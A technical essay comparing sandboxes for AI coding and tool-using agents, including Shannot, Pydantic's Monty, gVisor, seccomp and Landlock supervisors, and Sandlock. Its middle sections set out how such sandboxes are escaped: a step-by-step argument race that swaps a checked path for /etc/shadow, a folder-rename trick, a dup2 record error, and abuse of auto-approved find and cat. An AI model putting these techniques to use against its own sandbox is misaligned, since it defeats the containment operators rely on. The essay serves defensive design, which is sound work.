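An early version, Shannot 0.3.1, used bubblewrap to run single commands, such as `df -h` to show free disk space. A profile listed the permitted commands, and bubblewrap kept them from changing any file or using the network. An agent could diagnose a fault this way but couldn't propose a repair.

After Shannot moved to PyPy, the agent could submit scripts, and the controller could hold individual requests. Version 0.8.7 was still described as keeping file changes within the session, but by version 0.11.0 an approved write changed the real file. The move also gave up Bubblewrap's kernel-enforced limits, which had applied to every command, including faulty or malicious ones. In the newer design, a command that a reviewer approves runs on the real system as an ordinary program without stubs.

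Shannot's developer contrasts the tool with virtual machines and containers, saying of them: "Agent can't do real work — isolated from your actual system". This is true of task B but not in general, since the library upgrade in task A is also real work and suits a VM well.

According to the same documentation, Shannot provides "supervised execution, not absolute isolation". A fault in PyPy's interpreter could let a script escape, Shannot sets no limits on memory or processor time, and the virtual file system reveals some information about the paths behind it. For production servers, the developer recommends adding resource limits, an account with few rights and an access-control system such as SELinux. The limited guarantee suits Shannot's main purpose, which is to guard against a well-meaning agent with a bad idea. The developer describes the relationship with the agent as "collaborative,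 not adversarial".

### Monty and its host functions

Pydantic, the company behind a Python library that checks data, released a restricted interpreter called Monty in early 2026. Its engineers wrote Monty from scratch in Rust. It turns a subset of Python into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and executes those instructions itself. It can't load machine code from outside, and it has no instruction that opens a file or a network connection. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, such a capability "does not exist", rather than being blocked. Code can still access the clock and the operating system's source of random numbers, though the operator can switch both off. Pydantic calls the clock a weak capability because it lets code measure how long things take.

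Monty uses host functions in place of system calls. The operator writes a normal Python function, such as `get_price`, and gives its name to the sandbox. When the agent's code calls `get_price('B2')`, the interpreter pauses and passes the name and arguments out. The operator's function runs outside the sandbox with all the rights of the surrounding program, and the interpreter resumes with the result.

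File access works similarly. If the agent's code opens `/srv/shop/server.conf`, the interpreter pauses and passes a description of the operation to a separate component, which checks whether the operator has mounted a folder at that path. An edit changes the real file in a read-write mount, fails in a read-only mount, and stays in memory in an overlay. If there is no mount, the request goes to the operator's fallback function, or the code gets an error if the operator hasn't supplied one.

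Instead of giving the agent access to files, the shop's operator could write a host function `set_timeout(seconds)` that accepts whole numbers from 1 to 300 and edits `server.conf` itself. A one-line check can validate a call to `set_timeout` because its only argument is a number, whereas a rule about `write` can't easily distinguish a good line of configuration from a bad one. This seems to me the best argument for restricted interpreters, because the designer defines the operations that the agent can request.

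Pydantic states that Monty guarantees the code can reach only what the operator supplied, but not that the supplied functions are safe. A host function that accepts any path and returns the file's content lets the agent read the whole disk. `set_timeout` helps only if someone predicted that the fault would be a timeout.

### Starting from nothing

Pydantic's article on why most agents don't need a full sandbox calls the usual method "working backwards". Engineers start with a container in which everything is possible, then restrict the network, files and system calls until the result seems safe enough. Any restriction they forget can leave the system open to attack. Pydantic's interpreter, Monty, starts with no access, and the operator adds one function at a time, so forgetting a function only makes a task fail.

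This criticism is fair for containers that depend on a long list of forbidden calls, but less so for virtual machines, because their owners share folders one by one, much as Monty's operator adds functions.

Pydantic places Monty just above plain tool calling on a scale from control to capability. In the article's main example, which resembles task C, an agent compares the weather in London and Paris using three tools. With ordinary tool calls, the agent needed four rounds with the model, 12.2 seconds and $0.019. When the model wrote one short program for Monty instead, the agent needed two rounds, 9.1 seconds and $0.017. The saving comes from letting the model write code, so any sandbox that runs Python and can reach the three tools would provide most of it. Monty also lets the operator run a dozen lines of text processing without a container service or a cloud account.

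### Stopping at a request and resuming later

A controller on PyPy's pipe can delay its answer while a person thinks, but the sandboxed process has to stay alive and wait. Monty can be shut down in the meantime. Pydantic's *Snapshots* explains that when the code calls a host function, the operator's program can turn the whole interpreter into a string of bytes, including its variables and the exact point it has reached. The program can store those bytes in a database, stop the process and load them on another machine the next day. The code then resumes as if the function had just returned.

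This is possible because the interpreter holds no operating-system resources. An ordinary Python process may have open files, network connections and threads, which are hard to save because they exist partly in the kernel. Monty leaves all of these to the host. Pydantic says a snapshot takes a few kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for a microVM, which has to save the guest's memory, including the whole guest kernel.

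An obvious use of snapshots is to wait for approval. When an agent's program calls `restart_service`, it pauses, the operator's software saves a snapshot, and an administrator approves or rejects the call in the morning. The operator can also load one snapshot into several sessions and return a different result for the call in each, to compare what the program does next.

The operator has to mount the same folders again after restoring a Monty snapshot, and edits that existed only in an overlay are lost. Monty also doesn't check who made a snapshot. An attacker who could alter the stored bytes could alter the program's state, including its resource limits, so Pydantic tells operators to load only snapshots from a trusted source.

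### Speed and maturity

Pydantic's *Monty* includes a timing comparison that the company ran itself. "New sandbox" is the time it takes to get a fresh sandbox and compute `1 + 1` in it. "Ten commands" is a simple imitation of an agent's session.

| Sandbox | New sandbox | Ten commands | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monty, on the same machine | 0.80 ms | 0.40 ms | 1.20 ms |
| Monty, on Pydantic's commercial server software | 1.70 ms | 4.90 ms | 6.60 ms |
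| WebAssembly (wasmtime) | 16 ms | 180 ms | 200 ms |
| Docker, on the same machine | 195 ms | 700 ms | 900 ms |
| Hosted sandbox service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms | 1,900 ms |
| Pyodide, CPython compiled to WebAssembly | 2,700 ms | 35 ms | 2,700 ms |

According to Pydantic's notes to the table, Monty had two advantages. Its sandboxes came from a pool of processes that were already running, while every competitor had to start its sandbox from scratch. Monty also kept its variables between commands. The others had no lasting interpreter in this test, so they reran all the earlier commands before each new one and executed 55 commands instead of ten. An operator can keep a Python process running in a container, which would remove much of that extra work.

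Monty is surely still faster, but the difference matters less than it appears to from the table. The weather comparison took 9.1 seconds, presumably almost all of it spent on the model and the web requests. Starting a Docker container would have added about 2%. Start-up time matters more in a service that opens thousands of sandboxes an hour.

Pydantic's first published figure was far lower, at 0.004 milliseconds, but Monty then ran inside the program that used it. Monty's developers now advise against this for untrusted code because a crash in the interpreter, for instance when it runs out of memory, also crashes the surrounding program. The Python version therefore always runs the interpreter in separate worker processes, which start without the host's environment variables and the passwords these often contain. The host also treats every message from a worker as untrusted. PyPy had this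 two-process arrangement from the beginning.

Running Monty in a separate process contains a crash but not an attacker. Pydantic states that Monty has no system-call filter, container or virtual machine around it, so someone who took over a worker would have the rights of a normal program. Prefect, a software company whose FastMCP library runs agents' code in Monty by default, says of the embedded form, in a statement published by Pydantic, that "a sandbox escape is a host compromise". Pydantic reported in an early article that many people had tried to break out and nobody had succeeded, but in spring 2026 a contestant in the company's first public bounty broke the sandbox within 48 hours. Hewitt (2026) reports in *Hack Monty* that the fault was fixed in version 0.0.16.

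There is little other outside evidence. The developer Simon Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine the May release and reported that the limits on time, memory and recursion appeared to work as advertised.

Version 0.0.21 of Monty's core was still officially labelled "not ready for prime time". A companion package reached the same version on 9 August, according to the release list in Docs.rs' *monty-types 0.0.0* (2026). The Python package reached version 1.7.0 on 24 November, and Pydantic (2026) classes it as "Production/Stable", a label that developers choose themselves. The label suggests that Pydantic now expects customers to depend on Monty, but three and a half months is a short time to harden a new interpreter.

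### WebAssembly and shells without programs

WebAssembly applies the same principle to an instruction format rather than to a single language. Developers can compile programs written in C, Rust and other languages into this compact format, which was first made for web browsers. Its instructions can calculate and use an assigned block of memory, but none of them makes a system call. A WebAssembly program can reach the outside only through functions that the host supplies, and the WASI standard defines a common set of these for files, clocks and similar needs. To edit `server.conf`, the program would call the host's write function, and the host would allow or refuse the edit.

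A developer can compile CPython to WebAssembly and sandbox it instead of writing a new interpreter. A memory fault in CPython then damages only the program's own block of memory, as long as the WebAssembly runtime has no fault of its own. The two approaches can also be combined. In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) compiled Monty to WebAssembly, which placed one sandbox inside another.

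Models also write many shell commands, and some developers have built restricted interpreters for those. Strands Shell, from the toolkit Strands Agents, interprets the usual shell language and has its own versions of `grep`, `sed`, `curl`, `find` and dozens of other commands. A normal shell starts a separate program for each of these, but Strands Shell runs them as functions inside the process that uses it and never starts another program. The operator declares which folders, internal web addresses and credentials the shell can reach. In the introductory example, the shell gets a copy of a project folder under the name `/workspace`, so the agent can search and edit the copy without touching the original. Pydantic mentions two projects with a similar design, bashkit, which can already use Monty to run Python, and Vercel's just-bash.

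### Who writes the rules

In August 2014 Stinner, the developer of pysandbox, raised an objection on the Python developers' mailing list that applies to all these systems. He admitted that he had never looked at PyPy's sandbox, but he had heard that it doesn't work until someone writes a policy for it. He argued that this moves the complexity into the policy, which is very hard to write, especially as a list of permitted calls.

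Coghlan replied that the difficulty wasn't specific to PyPy. Fedora's sandbox command, which works at the operating-system level, also denies everything by default. He called sandboxes that deny everything "relatively easy, but also relatively useless". Allowing only some activities is the hard part, because people can often use the access they are given to gain more than the rule's author intended.

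This can easily happen with Shannot's sample profile, which approves `find` automatically, presumably because `find` searches for files. But `find` can also delete every file it finds or run a program of the user's choice on each. If Shannot checks only the name of the command, an agent could delete the shop's logs or restart its server without review. The profile also approves `cat` automatically, which can print password files as well as logs.

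The objection matters more for task B than for task C. Task C's policy consists of two or three host functions, each with a fixed web address, and the operator can test them like any other code. For task B, nobody knows before the diagnosis which file needs to change. Shannot leaves that part of the policy unwritten and has a person review each change. This brings back the careless approvals that Anthropic found among Claude Code's users, although reviewing a whole script's changes at once means fewer interruptions than approving every command.

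## The case for intercepting the system calls of ordinary programs

A restricted interpreter can't do most of task A, the library upgrade, because the compilers, package managers and test programs the upgrade uses are ordinary Linux programs that make system calls directly. Nobody is going to rewrite them for Monty, but system-call interception can sandbox them without changes.

Google's gVisor is the best-known system of this kind. Its developers call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", but object that each one must reserve memory in advance and boot a complete Linux kernel. They also reject the lighter option of using filters and namespaces to restrict a program that still makes system calls to the host's kernel, because they consider such a program "only one system call away from host compromise".

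### gVisor's imitation kernel

In gVisor, a program called the Sentry takes the kernel's place. It runs as an ordinary process on the host but looks like Linux to the sandboxed programs. Its developers wrote it in Go, which prevents most memory errors, and gave it its own version of Linux's file systems, memory management, processes, signals and networking.

gVisor's Sentry never forwards a program's call to the host. When a program calls `getpid` to learn its process ID, the Sentry looks up the ID in its own table and returns it. Inside gVisor, `dmesg`, which normally prints the kernel's log, prints jokes such as "Segmenting fault lines", so running it is a quick way to check which kernel is handling a program's calls.

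Some requests need the host. For example, the Sentry may have to make a host call to put a sandboxed program to sleep while it waits for data from another. But the Sentry chooses that call and fills in its arguments. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, kernel attacks typically combine carefully chosen calls with malicious arguments, and a sandboxed program has no direct way to send either to the host.

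A second process, the Gofer, runs outside the sandbox and controls which of the host's files the Sentry can reach. Suppose the operator has shared the folder `/srv/shop` with the sandbox. Before any untrusted code starts, the Gofer opens the folder and passes the Sentry a file descriptor for it, which is a number that stands for something already open. The traced write then goes as follows:

1. An ordinary Python interpreter makes the system call to open `/srv/shop/server.conf`. A filter on the process makes the host's kernel send the process a signal instead of carrying out the call.
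2. The signal starts a short piece of gVisor code inside the Python process. This code puts the call's number and arguments into memory shared with the Sentry and waits for an answer.
3. The Sentry works out that the path lies in the shared folder. It makes its own host call to open the file, starting from the folder's descriptor, and gives Python a file number from its own table.
4. Python's `write` takes the same route. The Sentry makes its own host call to write the text `timeout = 60`.
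5. The host's kernel changes the real file, and the Sentry returns the count of bytes to Python.

But if the operator hasn't shared the folder and `server.conf` is one of the container's own files, the original stays unchanged by default. gVisor's *Filesystem* describes a writable layer that collects all changes to those files instead.

Like PyPy's controller, the Sentry handles both the path and the text of the edit. An operator could in principle use them to judge each edit, but gVisor isn't built for that. It lets a program do most of what a container could do in the folders available to it, so it doesn't stop the program from writing a line to `server.conf` that would take the shop offline. In daily use, gVisor is therefore closer to a virtual machine than to Shannot.

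### How gVisor got faster

Steps 1 and 2 describe Systrap, the default method since 2023. Its predecessor used `ptrace`, a Linux facility for debuggers, to stop the program at every system call and hand control to the Sentry. That worked almost everywhere but was slow.

Systrap also has a shortcut, which *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) explains. On common Intel and AMD processors, programs usually make a system call with two instructions that together take up seven bytes, which is enough room for a jump to another place in memory. When gVisor's signal code first handles a call from such a pair, the Sentry can overwrite the pair with a jump to gVisor's own code. Later calls from that spot skip both the filter and the signal.

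gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends a different method on physical machines, where the Sentry uses KVM and the processor's virtualization features to catch calls. Systrap needs no such features and usually works better inside a rented cloud server, where Kata Containers has been hard to run efficiently.

File access used to be another bottleneck, because the Gofer performed every file operation for the Sentry. In 2023 the developers let the Sentry open files itself, as in step 3. gVisor (2023) reported that looking up a file's details became more than twice as fast and a set of realistic jobs took 12% less time.

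The change weakened security because the Sentry's filter can no longer forbid opening files altogether. The developers say they now depend less on the filter and more on Linux's own file isolation. The Sentry still can't get out of a shared folder or follow a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path). Operators can switch back to the older arrangement.

Interception barely slows a program that makes few system calls. Bogomolov's example is video encoding, which spends its time calculating. Compiling software makes far more calls because it constantly opens and reads files, so task A is among the jobs that gVisor slows down most.

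### A kernel inside a filter

The developers assume that an attacker may take over the Sentry, so they restrict it with the same Linux features that containers use. Its filter normally prevents it from starting programs or opening network connections. Sandboxed programs can still do both, because the Sentry imitates these operations. For networking, it builds the packets itself and writes them to a virtual network card.

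To reach the host, an attacker therefore needs one flaw in the Sentry and another in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry is allowed to use. The Sentry and the Linux kernel share no code, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both. The filter is a second barrier here, as it is for Firecracker.

A measurement by van Rijn and Rellermeyer (2021) seems to contradict this. In *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms*, they measured how much each system used the host's kernel. They were surprised to find that gVisor and Kata made more host calls than ordinary containers, which by their measure gave them a larger attack surface. They concluded that the security advantage of such systems could come only from their layers of defense.

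The count is a poor measure of what an attacker can do, because it does not distinguish calls composed by the Sentry from calls composed by a hostile program. It also describes an older version of gVisor, from before Systrap and before the Sentry could open files. Still, the finding shows that running a second kernel can add work for the host kernel.

gVisor's developers have tried to show that agents can live with the imitation. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three different agents in separate sandboxes, along with the Chrome browser, a chat server and the language models themselves. They also ran Docker inside gVisor and used it to build a browser package they didn't trust. This matters for the argument that Docker makes for microVMs, since an agent in gVisor can have its own Docker daemon too. Perot and Chen had to work around one fault, in the way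 a group of containers looked up one another's names. They admit that their setup has no practical purpose, but others use gVisor in earnest: engineers at Tencent, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), report running millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents.

### What the host's kernel can decide by itself

In a lighter design, programs keep using the host's kernel instead of an imitation one, and the operator configures the host's kernel to refuse certain requests. Linux has two mechanisms for this and a third for passing difficult cases to another program.

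A seccomp filter, which Docker also applies to its containers, can check only a system call's number and raw arguments. It can allow the call, refuse it or kill the caller. gVisor (2024) gives an example filter that allows ten calls, including `read`, `write` and `exit`, and kills the calling thread on any other. A thread under this filter could write to a file that was already open, but it would be killed if it tried to open `server.conf`.

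The filter can't make exceptions for particular files, because a program that opens a file passes the path as a memory address, and a seccomp filter can't read the program's memory. It can forbid opening files in general but can't distinguish `/srv/shop/server.conf` from a password file. Calls with many uses cause similar trouble. gVisor's developers give the example of `ioctl`, which controls many kinds of devices, and say that a secure filter can be impossible to write for a program that depends on such a call.

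Landlock fills part of this gap. A program without administrative rights can give the kernel a list of folders that the program may read or change, and the kernel enforces the list. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a new sandbox for AI agents, uses Landlock to restrict access to folders, to restrict the port numbers of TCP connections (the usual kind on the internet), and to keep a program from signalling processes outside the sandbox. But Landlock doesn't cover UDP, the other common kind of traffic, and its port rules don't identify the machine at the other end, so allowing port 443 for one website allows it for every website.

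The third mechanism, seccomp user notification, lets a separate process, called the supervisor, control how a system call is handled. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* explains that when the filter marks a call for notification, the kernel suspends the thread that made it. The supervisor receives the call's number and arguments, and can read the program's memory to find the path or network address that an argument points to. It can then tell the kernel to carry out the call, return an invented result or error, or perform the operation itself and return the result. For example, if the program tried to open a file, the supervisor can open it and add it to the program's table of open files.

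The table applies these mechanisms to decisions that an agent's operator might want to make.

| Decision | Seccomp filter | Landlock | Supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbid all network connections | Yes | TCP only | Yes |
| Allow changes only under `/srv/shop` | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allow connections to port 443 only | No | Yes, for TCP | Yes |
| Allow connections to one particular server | No | No | Yes |
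| Allow a command only with certain arguments | No | No | Yes, with precautions |
| Accept `timeout = 60` but refuse a harmful line | No | No | Only if someone can write the rule |

The supervisor is slower because each notification suspends the program until another process replies. It is also easy to trick.

### An argument that changes after the check

Suppose a supervisor allows an agent's program to open files only under `/srv/shop`. The program has two threads, sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share memory.

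1. The first thread makes the call to open a file. The path in memory is `/srv/shop/server.conf`.
2. The kernel suspends this thread and notifies the supervisor, which reads the path, finds it acceptable and tells the kernel to continue.
3. The second thread overwrites the path in memory with `/etc/shadow`, the file in which Linux keeps encrypted passwords.
4. The kernel reads the path to carry out the call, and opens `/etc/shadow`.

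*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes this attack as an argument race, along with many others that Garfinkel met while building a sandbox called Janus. An argument race is a kind of time-of-check to time-of-use race. It works only on arguments that stay in the program's memory, such as paths and network addresses. Plain numbers are safe because the kernel copies them when the program makes the call.

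Even if the sandbox reads the path safely, the same path can later lead to a different file. In another of Garfinkel's examples, the sandbox allows everything under `/tmp`, and a program working in `/tmp/foo/bar` opens `../../etc/shadow`. Each pair of dots means one folder up, so the path leads to the harmless `/tmp/etc/shadow`. After the check, a second process moves `bar` up one level to `/tmp/bar`, and the same path now leads to the real `/etc/shadow`.

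Garfinkel defended against the argument race by copying the path into the kernel's own memory before checking it, and making the kernel use that copy. This took about a quarter of the code in Janus's kernel module. Even so, Janus in 2003 didn't support multithreaded programs, because too many other races remained. That was tolerable when few Linux programs used threads, but it would exclude much of the software that agents run today.

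In the modern defense, the supervisor copies the path into its own memory, checks the copy, opens the file from the copy and gives the program the result. The original call never continues, so the kernel doesn't reread the path from the program's memory, and nothing the second thread writes there can change which file is opened. gVisor's Sentry is protected in much the same way because it handles every call itself and never lets one continue into the host's kernel.

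The Linux man-pages say that programmers must not use notification for decisions about security policy because of such races. This warning is sound for a supervisor that checks a call and then lets it continue, but it applies much less to one that performs the operation itself, which is the feature's documented purpose.

Besides races, a supervisor can fail because its own record of the kernel's state is wrong. Janus once kept a record of which network connections a program had opened, but its programmers forgot about `dup2`, a call that can replace one open connection with another under the same number. A program could therefore show Janus a permitted connection and then use a forbidden one. Several people read the code over several years without noticing the mistake. Garfinkel concluded that a supervisor should query the kernel instead of keeping a second record. gVisor avoids a second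 record in an unusual way, because the Sentry's table of open connections is the only one the sandboxed program has.

Refusing a system call can also do harm. Some programs start with full administrative rights and then make a system call to give them up. Garfinkel found that many never check whether that call succeeded, so if a sandbox refuses it, the program keeps running with full rights.

These difficulties kept interception from becoming a standard defense for a long time. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, had an interception tool called systrace from 2002. A later OpenBSD presentation lists races among the tool's problems and calls it hard to use intelligently. The presentation lists one success, a sandbox for the part of the remote-login program OpenSSH that runs before a user has logged in. OpenSSH is a single, well-understood program, while an agent runs a mixture of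 programs.

### Sandlock

Sandlock is an attempt to get the benefits of a supervisor without sending every system call through it. It has about 7,000 lines of Rust and runs on a developer's own Linux machine without administrative rights. Wang's employer, Multikernel Technologies, publishes it as free software.

Wang and Zheng argue that containers and virtual machines suit services that run for hours, while a coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. A start-up time of a few hundred milliseconds per command is noticeable when the command itself takes 50 milliseconds. They also think a fixed list of permissions fits agents badly. For example, an agent needs the network to install packages but usually not to run the tests that follow.

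When Sandlock can settle a rule before the program starts, such as which folders the program may change, it passes the rule to Landlock or a seccomp filter, and the kernel enforces it with almost no overhead. The supervisor handles only calls that must be decided while the program runs, including connections to named servers, the starting of new programs, and file changes that the user wants to hold back. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule without a race condition, Sandlock refuses the operation.

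For a network connection, the supervisor defends against the argument race by copying the destination address, checking the copy and making the connection itself through a duplicate of the program's network socket. It looks up the names of permitted servers once, at the start, so an attacker can't later point an approved name at a different machine. If the user limits web requests to certain pages of a server, Sandlock sends the traffic through a small proxy that reads each request. For encrypted connections, this works only if the sandboxed program accepts a certificate that Sandlock supplies. Otherwise, Sandlock can check only the server's address.

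Starting a program needs a different defense because the call replaces the process that makes it, which the supervisor can't do from outside. Sandlock freezes every thread and process that shares the caller's memory, reads the command's arguments, and only then lets the call continue. If the system doesn't allow the freeze, the program doesn't start.

The supervisor can call a function in the user's own software to react to these events. In the paper's example, the function watches for a new program, then cuts off the network and blocks a password file for the rest of the run. In task A, an operator could use this to allow downloads while packages install and block them when the tests begin. The protection comes from the network rule that a command's name triggers, and Wang and Zheng stress that the name is only a hint, since hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or write its own version.

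Sandlock can also hold back file changes. When the agent's program opens `server.conf` to edit it, the supervisor redirects the edit to a separate folder. Later reads in the sandbox return the edited version, but the real file stays the same until the end of the run, when the user accepts or discards the changes. The supervisor doesn't handle the `write` call, so it doesn't check the text being written, and the write runs at the kernel's normal speed.

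Sandboxes can be chained so that each has different rights. For example, one stage can read private files but can't use the network, and the next can use the network but receives only what the first passes on. This is meant to defend against prompt injection. A stage that reads an untrusted web page can't send private data anywhere if it has neither the data nor a connection. Wang and Zheng caution that a hijacked stage can still put misleading text into what it passes on, and that the developer has to find a sensible way to divide the task.

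### Sandlock's measurements

Wang and Zheng first ran ten checks of whether Sandlock enforces its rules. The checks covered reading and writing inside and outside the permitted folders, connecting to permitted and forbidden servers, and blocking a stage from a private folder it had no permission to access. Two others tested the limits on processes and memory. Sandlock passed all ten, but they tested only ordinary function, and none involved an attacker trying to break out.

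Wang and Zheng took their timings on a machine with a six-core laptop processor. To measure start-up, they ran `/bin/echo`, a program that prints a line and ends. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of around 6. Docker took about 44 times as long. They also tested a program that sends a 256-byte message and waits for the reply, and Redis, a database that handles many small requests.

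| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redis, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Redis, reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Redis, time within which 99% of requests finish | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |
| One message and its reply, typical time | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

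The Redis result shows that rules enforced by the kernel add almost no overhead. The test barely exercised the supervisor, because it used Sandlock's default fixed rules and hardly any calls reached the supervisor. The message test measures interception. With both ends of the exchange in a sandbox and the supervisor handling every message, each round trip took about 35 microseconds longer. That is trivial beside a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second, but a test suite that makes a million round trips to a local database would take 35 seconds longer.

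Wang and Zheng report no timing for captured file changes. This matters because compilers open thousands of files, and each opening would go through the supervisor. They also offer a second method, which avoids this step by capturing changes in a special file system. Python, Node, the build tool `make` and the test tool `pytest` ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders, but compatibility still needs a wider study.

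Wang and Zheng call the evaluation preliminary and acknowledge several limits of Sandlock. It needs Linux 6.12 or newer. Its memory limit counts only the memory a program requests through certain calls, which is enough to contain a faulty program but not one that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine's memory. Most importantly, they assume that the host's kernel has no exploitable flaws. They write that "a microVM remains the right answer" for hostile customers who share a machine.

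Sandlock differs from gVisor mainly in making that assumption. Under Sandlock, most of an agent's calls still reach the host's kernel, an exposure that gVisor's developers set out to remove. Wang and Zheng reply that an imitation kernel such as gVisor's slows down build tools and breaks some of them. The right choice depends on the threat. Sandlock's rules are enough to stop a mistaken deletion or an injected command that reads a login key, with a delay that few users would notice. An agent with a working kernel exploit calls for gVisor or a virtual machine.

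### The sandboxes built into coding agents

The makers of coding agents have mostly chosen fixed rules enforced by the kernel. Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, used bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt, Apple's built-in system of access rules, on Macs. That year, OpenAI's Codex combined Landlock with a seccomp filter on Linux. The rules also apply to every program a command starts, so a package's install script has no more access than the command that launched it.

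Claude Code's design checks only network requests individually, using a proxy outside the sandbox that looks at each request's domain. File access depends on the folder. In task A, the agent can edit anything in the repository, and the kernel blocks changes elsewhere. In task B, the operator has to decide in advance whether to allow writes to `/srv/shop`.

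## Which work each approach permits and which it blocks

Whether an agent can finish a job in a sandbox depends on what the job needs to access. In the table below, "works" means the operator only has to share a folder and allow some network addresses. "Works with setup" means someone also has to write functions, grant more permissions or change how the job runs.

| Task | Virtual machine | Container | Intercepted ordinary program | Restricted interpreter |
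| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Upgrade a library and make the tests pass | Works | Works, but with setup if the tests start containers | Works in gVisor, with rare incompatibilities; works with setup in Sandlock | Fails |
| B. Repair a live web server | Fails without a login to the server | Fails unless the operator gives up most of the isolation | Fails in gVisor; works with setup in Sandlock | Works with setup in Shannot |
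| C. Combine a few API calls into a summary | Works | Works | Works | Works with setup in Monty; fails in Shannot |

Task A suits a virtual machine because the guest kernel is a complete Linux kernel. A container also uses a complete kernel, the host's, but if the tests start their own containers, the operator has to grant the broad powers that Docker warns about. In Sandlock, the operator has to give each build tool access to its temporary folders. Wang and Zheng report that Python's compiled extension modules loaded normally in Sandlock. Its optional memory limit counts all the memory a program reserves, so it could end programs that reserve far more than they use, as Java programs often do.

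### What restricted interpreters leave out

Task A fails in a restricted interpreter because the agent can't start the package manager or the tests. An operator could write a host function that runs `pytest`, but the tests would then run outside the sandbox.

Pydantic's *Limitations* lists what Monty lacked in late November 2026:

| Kind of gap | Missing from Monty | Work that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
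| Packages | Everything from outside the standard library, including compiled extension modules | Numerical work with NumPy |
| Other programs | `subprocess` and `multiprocessing` | Compiling, running tests |
| Threads | `threading` | Programs that do several things at once with threads |
| Direct access to network and C code | `socket` and `ctypes` | Running a web server |
| Other standard modules | `enum`, `logging`, `io`, `struct`, `urllib` and others | Much existing Python code |
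| Syntax | `yield`, `del`, decorators on methods, `async for` and others | Code that produces values one at a time |
| Classes | Metaclasses and user-defined exceptions | Many libraries, even those written purely in Python |

Pydantic leaves `socket`, `subprocess`, `multiprocessing`, `threading` and `ctypes` out of Monty on purpose because they would breach the sandbox. Most of the other missing features are unfinished work, and Pydantic has added some of them quickly. Monty didn't support classes when Willison tried it in February. Pydantic's *The Python Subset*, from late August, lists 13 standard modules and rules out inheritance between classes and the `match` statement. By late November, Monty had more than 30 modules and supported `match` and inheritance from classes written in Python.

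Monty will never support third-party packages or the full standard library, according to a summary by the podcast Talk Python. The summary quotes Monty's developer, Samuel Colvin, as "amazed by how much LLMs just don't need classes", though his team has since added support for them.

An unsupported feature hinders an agent little if it produces a clear error, because language models, as Willison points out, are good at reading an error message and trying another way. Monty rejects unsupported syntax before it runs the program, so a `del` in the last line can't leave a job half done. A missing function is riskier because the error comes only when the program reaches it, and by then earlier host calls may have changed something. An operator can catch many of these cases by running Monty's type checker first, since missing functions also fail that check.

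Willison (2026), in *pydantic-monty investigation*, found that unsupported features in Monty's May release generally produced structured errors. But Pydantic documents a few differences from normal Python that produce no error. For example, a Python class can define `__bool__` to determine whether its objects count as true or false. Monty ignores that definition, so every such object counts as true. If an agent writes a class for search results that counts as false when empty, the code under `if results:` will run even when there are no results, and the program will give a wrong answer without warning.

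PyPy's older sandbox handles unsupported operations more harshly. If a program calls `os.readlink`, which looks up where a symbolic link points, the controller crashes and the sandboxed process ends. Some other operations end the process directly with a "Fatal RPython error", and most built-in modules are switched off. According to PyPy, none of this is a security hole, but an agent whose process ends loses all its variables and learns little about what to change. Python 3.7 and later versions also require the `_thread` module, which may matter for escapes from the sandbox, according to PyPy's documentation.

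For task C, Monty's operator only has to write two or three host functions that query the permitted services. The agent's code then compares numbers and assembles text, which Monty does well. Shannot fails at this task because its sandbox blocks all network connections. Shannot is better suited to the live server in task B because it already has rules for files and commands, whereas Monty's operator would have to write a host function for every kind of repair.

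### A drug-information agent that needs very little Python

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose work resembles task C. DrugClaw answers questions about medicines, such as how many reports of nausea US regulators have received for the heart drug atenolol. Each of its 57 connectors is a piece of Python that retrieves records from a source such as a regulator's database.

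For each part of a question, DrugClaw works as follows:

1. The model reads the description of a connector's inputs and outputs and writes a short program that uses it.
2. A checker rejects the program if it contains a `while` loop, a class, a `with` statement or any of several other constructs. The program may import only four modules: `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`.
3. The program runs under a time limit with a short list of built-in functions, which excludes `open`, `eval` and `exec`.
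4. If the checker rejects the program or the program fails, DrugClaw passes the original question to the connector's standard retrieval function.

This language is much smaller than Monty's, yet the checker rejected fewer than 1% of the programs, and fewer than 0.5% of connector calls timed out. Rejections can be this rare because almost every program calls one known function, selects some of the records and perhaps computes a median. The model never has to install a package or start another program, and the connectors do all the difficult work outside the restricted language. A rejected program does little harm because the standard retrieval function still returns records.

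The 1% doesn't include programs that passed the check but retrieved the wrong records, and it doesn't measure security. DrugClaw's checker is a language filter of the kind that PyPy's developers rejected. It hides the connector's internals from the program, but Wang and colleagues don't describe similar protection for ordinary lists, and access to one can be enough to begin an escape.

A coding agent couldn't expect anything like this rejection rate under the same rules, since running a project's tests already requires starting another program.

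### How often gVisor breaks ordinary programs

gVisor can start other programs, but they work correctly only where its imitation kernel behaves like Linux. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, measured how often it doesn't. Tencent trains agents on programming tasks, so the measurements are directly relevant to task A.

The engineers ran 74,379 test cases from ten collections of tasks, most of them based on real code repositories. They ran each case under both gVisor and runc, the standard program for starting containers, which leaves system calls to the host's kernel. The table gives the share that passed, with five of the ten collections listed separately.

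| Collection | Cases | runc | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
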